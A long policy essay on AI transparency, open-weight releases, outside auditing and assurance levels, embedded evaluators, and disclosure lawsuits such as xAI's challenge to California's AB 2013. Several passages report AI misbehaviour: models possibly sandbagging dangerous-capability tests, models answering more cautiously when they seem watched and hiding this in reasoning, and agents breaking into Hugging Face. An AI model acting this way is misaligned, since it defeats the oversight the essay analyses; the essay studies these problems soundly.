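Apertus is one of the exceptions. Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released the first version in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. The latest version comes in two sizes and also accepts images and audio. In their technical report, *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) aim to make every claim traceable to something they have released. They have released the weights, the training code, the tests, a list of the datasets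 with exact versions and licences, and a charter stating how the model should behave.

The developers also publish copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If a researcher notices that the model refuses harmless medical questions, she can put the same questions to the copies from before and after each stage, find where the refusals began, and search that stage's data for a cause. With a closed model, she would have to ask the developer.

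Other questions are open to outsiders as well, though some take far more work:

| Question | What to examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is a particular website or book in the training data? | The listed datasets | The amount of text to search |
| Did the developers respect websites' requests not to be used? | The datasets and the code that prepared them | Finding out what each website had requested |
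| Had the model already seen the test questions? | The datasets and the tests | Reworded questions are hard to spot |
| Does the published recipe really produce this model? | All the data, code and settings | Repeating the full training needs a supercomputer |

The novelist from earlier would be much better off here because she could have someone search the datasets for her books instead of relying on a summary. She would still have to trust that the list is complete, because proving that the developers used nothing else is much harder than finding something they did use.

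The published training steps also include details that a shorter account might leave out. For instance, the developers gave the smaller model a final round of training based on the charter but released the larger one without it, which would be useful to know when comparing the two models' behaviour.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, also intended to let others reproduce, audit and extend every stage. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are less capable than the best open-weight ones, and that the most capable models are closed. Checking Apertus thoroughly therefore reveals little about the models that worry regulators most. It may still help researchers develop methods that work on other models, which is part of Lambert's case for openness.

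### Released weights cannot be recalled

The strongest argument against open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article on a dispute over GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic argued the following month that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic screens requests to its own closed models and can shut down a user's account, but Z.ai can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

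Anthropic has a commercial reason to make this argument because it sells access to closed models, but its point about recall is correct. Defenders of open models mostly reply that closing them has dangers of its own. In the MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Other experts cited there see safety advantages, by analogy with open-source software. Defenders could also cite the California report, which advises policymakers to consider only the risk a model adds to that of existing technology. By that test, releasing a model no more dangerous than those already available does little extra harm.

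That last reply works better for Apertus than for a model near the frontier. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the pattern holds, defenders have roughly that long after a closed model acquires a dangerous ability before anyone can download an unfiltered model with the same ability. A series of releases can also add up to a large risk even if each one adds only a little.

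Developers can add some protection. The official Apertus download requires users to accept acceptable-use rules and lets the developers send them updates. But the licence lets people pass copies on, and anyone who gets a copy that way can skip the rules. Other developers put restrictions in their licences, but Lambert says courts have mostly not tested these restrictions. Somebody planning a cyberattack would probably ignore them.

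Releasing a model can also bring the risks of openness without all of its benefits. People can misuse a model if they have its weights, but many of the checks in the Apertus example require its data and code. Lambert classes Z.ai's GLM models as open-weight rather than open-source, so releasing GLM-5.3 created the risk that Anthropic describes without giving outsiders everything they would need to audit the model. The argument that openness lets the public check a model is strongest for models like Apertus, and companies that release only weights should not get full credit for openness.

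### How much to publish, and who takes the risk

Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know enough to judge a developer's conduct, but they accept that some information should go only to a government or an auditor. Supporters of full openness want outsiders to have enough information to study the model and, with sufficient computing power, rebuild it. They see a developer that redacts its own reports as another small group deciding what everyone else may know.

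The two proposals also put different people at risk. If a developer publishes only documents, the public bears the risk that they are wrong or omit something important. Releasing weights puts at risk anyone the model might be used against, including people in countries that had no say in the developer's decision.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model write working malware. If the model is closed, she can tell the developer, which can block the prompt for all users at once, but the public has to trust that the fix works. If the model is open, the developer can publish a corrected version for anyone to examine, but an attacker who has already downloaded the old one can keep using it.

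## The case for outside auditors with inside access

If developers publish only documents, the public has to trust what they wrote, and if they release a model's weights, they can't take them back. Supporters of auditing hope to avoid both problems by having qualified outsiders examine confidential evidence inside the company and publish their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for giving outside auditors inside access. They see two weaknesses in a developer's assessment of itself. Its staff may overlook a danger, especially in a close-knit team where people keep their doubts to themselves. And because the company wants to release the model, managers may press staff to test less or approve it sooner. Publishing more would fix neither weakness, because the company would still choose the tests and decide what to report. Some of the evidence should also stay confidential,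 since a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a pathogen could itself help them do it.

They also expect public information to become a less reliable guide over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where the public cannot test them, and future models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

There is still little direct evidence that audits make AI safer. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, which supports outside testing. But full auditing did not yet exist when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, so they rely heavily on the record of other industries.

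### Checking the whole company

The proposed audit has two parts. Auditors verify the developer's claims, for example that it ran a certain test before release. They also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against its own safety policies, the law and good industry practice. A developer could pass the first part and fail the second if it ran the test that its system card describes but the test was too easy.

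The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures such as stolen weights, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The California and New York laws leave out this last category, so an auditor working only from them would skip it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. Suppose auditors test a company's public chatbot and correctly find that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company may also run an internal version that never refuses, or give the chatbot a new tool the week after the auditors leave. The chatbot may refuse to plan an attack but help with every step when another program splits the work into small requests. A thief who copies the weights from a badly guarded server can also run the model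 without the company's filters.

Auditors would therefore examine the company's models, how it makes decisions, and how it uses its computing hardware. Computing records can reveal a large training run that nobody told the auditors about. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument from the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

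### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year investigation can both be called an "audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditors checked for themselves. The level describes confidence in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

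| Level | Time | Access (each level adds to the one above) | What auditors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; reasoning traces; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
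| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; practice that differs from policy | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The internals of all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring |
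| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; physical checks of hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised chip supplies |

If a developer said it had tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons and had found little risk, an AAL-1 team could run its own tests but would mostly accept the company's account of what it had done. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests, read the release checklist and interview the people who signed it. AAL-3 auditors would have been watching while the company trained the model, so they could probably tell whether the company had kept a more dangerous version out of the tests. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company might be forging its records. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be necessary for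 checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. The leaders might be, for example, companies that had released or built a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. They count the nonprofit evaluator METR's early review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

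The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The state laws treat a developer as large if its revenue is above $500 million, and $1 million is only 0.2% of that threshold. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from an audit requirement.

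AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels recommended for now, would not reliably catch a company that lies. AAL-1 auditors accept most of the company's statements without verifying them, and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A developer that hid its research as the tobacco companies did might pass either audit. These audits would still be worth having if most failures come from haste and carelessness, but they would do little to reassure anyone whose main worry is dishonesty.

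### Amodei's move beyond transparency

During 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went from supporting transparency laws to asking for mandatory outside checks. He explained the change in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Anthropic had supported the California, New York and Illinois laws because the risks were still too unclear for detailed rules, and disclosure could supply the evidence needed to write them. Bommasani and colleagues had made the same argument.

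By June he thought the evidence was available. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he saw as proof that AI had become a matter of national security. But this example showed only what one model could do, and California had not yet published its first summary of incident reports.

He proposed that every model above a compute threshold be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tester found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer. It would also set up a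 system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

Amodei modeled this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. Brundage and colleagues also admire aviation's safety record, but they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work. An aviation-style regulator for AI could fail the same way if it lacked the staff to do its own checks.

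In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how dangerous a misaligned group of agents could become. Both reasons concern what happens inside a company before release, so he asked frontier developers to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of its own staff. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the other developers.

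He also acknowledged that, although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

The September commitment gave evaluators deeper access than the June proposal but less power. They could publish a damning report, but a government could use it to block a release only if another law allowed that. In November, Amodei combined the two ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement and to pace frontier AI development more generally.

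In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports two further conditions: states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and complying with the new law should not protect a company from being sued when it fails to take reasonable care.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law, because it would make competitors bear costs that Anthropic has already accepted. Brundage and colleagues argue for wide participation because only careful companies pay for audits when they are optional. The argument is fair, but a company that only wanted to burden its rivals could also make it.

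### How far the comparison with financial audit holds

Brundage and colleagues borrow from food safety, aviation and computer security, but they find the most to learn from financial auditing. Accountants check a company's figures against its confidential records and also test its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. An AI auditor could similarly rerun a safety test and check whether the head of safety can actually stop a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow.

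AI auditors could also face liability as accountants do. An accountant who negligently approves false accounts can be sued or professionally sanctioned. Brundage and colleagues want governments to oversee AI auditors and penalise negligent or misleading work, though they say the field still needs clear liability rules. They also expect audits to help businesses that use AI show in court that they took reasonable care. In Amodei's view, a clean audit could be evidence that a developer took care, but it should not end the case.

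Financial auditing has also failed badly, most famously at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues blame auditors' dependence on a few large clients, and want AI audit firms to avoid relying on any one company for much of their revenue. This will be hard for a specialist firm, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A big accounting firm would have plenty of other clients but need to hire people who understand the models.

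Accountants also have written standards for matters such as when a company may record a sale as revenue. No such standard exists for how often a model may deceive its users in tests before it is too dangerous to release. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could check. Good benchmark scores may show only that a model has learned to do well on benchmarks.

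Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This would let auditing begin before everyone agrees on what counts as safe. An auditor doesn't have to judge whether a test was any good to establish that a company skipped it after claiming to have run it. But readers may assume that a clean report covers more than the claims the auditor checked. Financial auditors have long had this problem, since the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud.

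The profession is also young. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September) that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Otherwise, nobody can audit that role's work. Many suitable experts own shares in the developers, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors.

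The most basic difference is that a company's accounts cover a fixed period, while its AI products keep changing. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to apply only to a stated version and settings and to expire after a significant change, but the field has not agreed on what counts as significant.

Unlike a financial ledger, a model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning traces that they had recognised the person. Newer ones did not, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

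Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors would probably need samples from real use and tests designed to provoke problems that have not yet occurred.

### Capture, redaction and access to people

Chiodo calls Amodei's understanding of the task "extremely naive". One of his complaints is that access to information can be almost worthless by itself. An auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can do no more than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko.

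This objection applies more strongly to a document review than to what Brundage and colleagues or Amodei propose. Brundage and colleagues include interviews with key staff even at AAL-1, and more extensive ones at AAL-2. Embedded evaluators can ask an engineer directly why a log has a gap. The Illinois law is more open to the objection because it entitles auditors to "materials" but does not mention interviews.

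But Chiodo expects embedded auditors to go to staff drinks on Friday nights, enjoy them, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The usual safeguards deal mainly with money. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay should never depend on the findings, and lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Others on the team would have to disclose any shares they own. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

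None of this stops auditors and company staff from becoming friends. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. A better safeguard is to have somebody else check the auditors' work. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would use several audit organisations and an oversight body that could inspect the audit itself. An embedded team could then gather evidence that outsiders would miss, while people without social ties to the company reviewed the team's conclusions.

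Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take the access away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the September commitment as permanent, but no law required Anthropic to keep it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a regulator, and the bank cannot remove one for writing a critical report. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still soften its findings to keep its access. Voluntary terms also vary between companies. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors gave them less than employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Amodei's proposed legislation could solve much of this if it gave evaluators a legal right of access and let someone other than the developer choose them.

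The hardest objection to answer is that the company can redact the auditors' reports. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Under Amodei's September terms, it can remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

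Some redaction is necessary, since a report that explained how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But "proprietary" covers much more, because almost anything important about how a company trains its models could be useful to a competitor. A company could therefore remove the same paragraph for sincere commercial reasons or to hide bad news.

METR's agreement lets it tell readers whether Anthropic made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. That makes a misleading report less likely, but readers still cannot see the redacted evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers.

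Brundage and colleagues propose sometimes giving a regulator the full report, and at AAL-3 the oversight body would always receive it. If that body could also overrule a redaction, the developer would no longer make the final decision about what counts as a trade secret. Other researchers still could not study whatever stayed confidential, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements without seeing the evidence behind them.

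## The case against relying on disclosure

Supporters of publication and supporters of auditing agree that developers should have to disclose more than they do now. Some developers, free-market lawyers and advisers to President Trump think disclosure rules already cost too much. Some safety groups, by contrast, think disclosure changes so little that legislators should not accept it in place of limits on what companies may build.

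### What a rival could learn

xAI has made the commercial objection most fully, in its lawsuit against AB 2013, the California law that requires summaries of training data. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company's lawyers argue that much of the difference between one developer's model and another's comes from the data each has found. Many developers train on the websites of federal and state courts, for example. A developer that also found a less obvious source of legal texts, or assembled its own collection of briefs, might build a better legal model, but it would lose the advantage once competitors knew where to look. The size of the datasets and the way the developer cleaned them could also help a rival work out what its own training lacks.

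The lawyers add that consumers would gain little in return. People choosing a chatbot want to know how well it works, and most lack the expertise to learn anything from a description of its datasets. Competitors have that expertise, so in xAI's view the law gives them a "roadmap".

This argument is much stronger against a detailed list of sources than against a general summary. xAI has posted a general summary and says that it reveals no trade secrets. What it fears is that California will demand more, since the law does not say how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. On appeal it went further and argued that even a partial account could tip off rivals, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

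MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* quotes a brief from researchers who support the law. They argue that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material and leaked test questions, and that nobody can reliably find these problems from a model's outputs alone. They are right about the outputs, but a general summary would not reveal most of these problems either. Disclosures that are more useful to the researchers would probably also reveal more to xAI's competitors.

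### Copying and attacks

Rivals can also train their own models on a model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they contain the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full traces of o1, its first reasoning model. Another reason was safety monitoring. OpenAI hoped to check the traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user, which required the model to write freely. OpenAI therefore did not want to train it to keep its traces polite or within policy. But it also did not want to show users the unpolished text, so it gave them a summary instead.

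The worry about copying is realistic. AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 30, 2026* (2026) reports that an OpenAI lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that "generally all the AI companies" do this and, when pressed, answered "partly". The same month, the Trump administration announced that it would share information about foreign distillation with American developers.

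Disclosure can also help attackers. Suppose a developer reports that its filters stopped 97% of attempts to get help with hacking, and describes the attempts that got through. The details that help outside researchers judge the filters could also let criminals copy the successful attempts. The developer can often avoid this by fixing the weakness before publishing the details, as software companies do. But that does not work if the weakness has no fix, or if the model's answer is itself dangerous, such as a working method for growing a pathogen.

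A summary of training data is less obviously useful to an attacker. xAI says AB 2013's exemptions, such as the one for defence systems, show that California knows the information is sensitive. But a state can reasonably withhold information about a military system without thinking that a description of a consumer chatbot's data is dangerous.

### Whether a state can make a company speak

American companies have constitutional objections as well as commercial ones. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that mandatory disclosure is compelled speech and that the First Amendment protects a right not to speak. It adds that forcing a company to reveal a trade secret can amount to taking its property, which the Fifth Amendment allows only for public use and with fair payment.

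How a court treats the speech argument depends heavily on which test it applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

| Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
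| *Zauderer* review, for some commercial speech | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

Courts once reviewed most factual disclosures by businesses under the *Zauderer* standard, but they have become less predictable. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. In 2024, it blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products pose to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with ones that make a company call its own product harmful.

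In the xAI case, Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend AB 2013 while the lawsuit continued. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because customers could use them to choose between models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information.

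But the judge applied intermediate scrutiny, which is harder for the state to satisfy than the *Zauderer* standard. He allowed xAI to try to show later that the summaries are of little use or that the law requires more than necessary, and wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing". He also rejected, for now, xAI's claim that the law is too vague.

The property claim also failed at this stage. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too generally (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sees one point in xAI's favour. The law covers models released since 2022, more than two years before California passed it, so developers could have expected at the time to keep their data secret. But OpenAI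 and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that complying means giving away secrets.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused his part of the case. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the main constitutional questions will stay open unless the appeal judges choose to address them.

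A broad ruling on speech could also threaten the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based on property or vagueness would probably do less damage to them. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AB 2013, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

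If xAI won broadly, the frontier laws might be harder to defend than AB 2013. AB 2013 mainly requires developers to disclose facts, such as when they collected their data. The frontier laws require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which are judgments about how dangerous their own products are. These summaries are closer to the child-safety reports the Ninth Circuit blocked. The states could reply that developers choose their own methods and words and don't have to agree with the government.

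A drug-pricing case before the Supreme Court could affect whether AI developers can use trade secret claims to resist disclosure. The Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug-price disclosure by two votes to one, according to PYMNTS, and the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court invited the federal government to give its view. One question in PhRMA's petition (2026) is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. Few people would have called AI highly regulated in 2022, so AI developers might still have a property claim even if the drug companies lose on that point.

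### Who benefits from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, controls the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups.

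The economic argument holds even if Anthropic is sincere. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, record-keeping and someone to write the reports whether it has 50 employees or 5,000. For a large company, this expense is negligible. A company that already publishes long system cards has a further advantage when the law begins to require them, because its competitors have to catch up.

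Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. That does not really answer the argument. A better answer is that the frontier laws put most of the duties and all of the civil penalties on large developers, and a start-up that never trains a frontier model has no duties under them. AB 2013 is more open to the charge because it has no size threshold, though a short summary of training data should not cost much to write.

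Capture would be a more serious danger in a system where the government can block releases, as Amodei has proposed. A large developer could afford to wait several months for approval, but a start-up might run out of money. By September 2026, Sacks was arguing that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described fears about AI as "becoming a panic". Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has commercial interests, as Anthropic does.

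Liability needs no thresholds or approved forms, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish. But liability normally starts after somebody has been hurt, and the person who sues has to show what went wrong inside a system that outsiders understand poorly. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the disasters the frontier laws cover, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

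People who want stricter rules also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Sacks fears that the two companies will get rules too expensive for their competitors, while safety advocates fear that they will get rules too weak to restrain them.

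### Telling fewer people

Supporters of disclosure can answer many of the objections about its harms by changing who receives the information. xAI could tell the public that it licensed a large collection of legal texts and name the suppliers only to a regulator. Outside evaluators could read a model's full reasoning traces under a confidentiality agreement, which would give rivals nothing to train on. A government agency could see the attacks that got past a filter while the public saw only how many there were.

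SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj describes as a "safety valve" that may also protect the law from property claims. AB 2013 has no such provision, which helps explain why xAI challenged it. A legislature could probably remove much of the property claim by allowing similar redactions.

This reply works only if redaction is narrow. The state frontier laws let the developer decide what to redact. A stricter law could list what a developer may remove, such as the names of data suppliers or instructions that would help an attacker, and let an official reverse unjustified redactions.

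Restricted disclosure also leaves some problems unsolved. A report written for officials is still speech the government ordered, so a company could object to it on First Amendment grounds. It also costs as much to write as a public one. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on her drawings gains nothing from a list that only a regulator can read. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* opposes letting companies decide what the public learns about their systems. The institute, which defends free speech, supports AB 2013 because it thinks people need accurate information about products.

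### A weak plan, perfectly followed

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to hold back a model only if it scores at least 95% on a test of how to make biological weapons. Its next model scores 90%, well above most specialists. The developer publishes the score and releases the model. Because it followed its framework and told the truth, it has broken none of the state frontier laws, and an Illinois auditor could correctly report that it complied. Better-informed readers would not change this, because the law gives nobody the power to reject the 95% threshold.

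Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* makes this criticism systematically. It rates SB 53 from 0 upwards on ten principles of AI governance, and the law does not fully meet any of them:

| Rating | Principles |
|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Security, transparency, cooperation |
| 1 (vague) | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design, reliability |
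| 0 (absent) | Data stewardship, explainability |

SB 53 gets a low mark for safety because it gives no one the power to stop a release. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, or to keep checking that it works reliably. It gets only a partial rating even on transparency, because it requires plenty of disclosure but no check on whether anybody has understood it. According to the analysis, preventing catastrophes requires proven abilities, verified compliance and institutions to oversee both, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

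This is somewhat unfair to SB 53, which also requires large developers to summarise the findings of their risk assessments and keep the promises in their frameworks. The data stewardship rating also leaves out AB 2013, a separate law that covers some of the same topics. But neither point makes up for the lack of a minimum safety standard.

Critics also worry that a disclosure law takes the place of a stronger one. A company that fears limits may support reporting if that ends the demand for limits, and a legislator who has just passed an AI safety law has less reason to pass another. The Washington Legal Foundation, which dislikes disclosure rules for different reasons, similarly observes that such a rule "allows a politician to tell the electorate she did something".

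California's history gives this argument some support. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board. Stanford Law School notes that SB 53 kept transparency and incident reporting but had no substantive safety mandates. SB 1047 had already been vetoed, though, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law.

In June 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives released a draft bill that would require safety frameworks nationally and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said it "falls short of the framework necessary" to protect Americans, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would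 turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Both objected mainly to what the states would lose. A modest disclosure law may be worth having on its own but still be a bad bargain if states must give up the power to pass stricter ones.

Industry and labour groups opposed the draft too, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

### What a binding promise is worth

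Before SB 53, a developer could drop a safety commitment whenever it became inconvenient. Now a large developer has to explain the change publicly or risk a fine. This helps most when a competitor has just released something better and managers want to skip a test, because that is when a voluntary promise is least reliable. The safety staff can then point out that skipping the test would be illegal.

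Publication also gives critics something definite to attack. In the example above, anyone could compare the 95% threshold with those of other developers and ask why it was so high. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supports AB 2013 in court, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". Legislators seem able to build on transparency. Illinois added an audit, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) reported new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. So disclosure has not ended the demand for limits there so far.

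If the state can punish a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, the company's lawyers will advise it to be vague. A promise such as "We will delay release if the risk is unacceptable" is almost impossible to break. The disclosure rules limit this a little by requiring developers to describe their thresholds, but they do not specify how precise the description must be. Binding promises are therefore most useful when someone outside the company can reject bad ones, which would require a minimum standard or a regulator with the power to ask for changes.

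The two sets of objections also pull legislators in opposite directions. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to require facts about a product rather than judgments, because laws that require facts are easier to defend in court. But the safety groups care most about judgments, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release. A direct limit might be easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than a reporting rule, because a law that forbids the release of a model until it passes a test regulates mainly what a company does. A broad victory for xAI might therefore leave legislators who still wanted to act with few options except direct limits, which developers like least.

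### Four questions

Much of the disagreement about disclosure comes down to four questions of fact:

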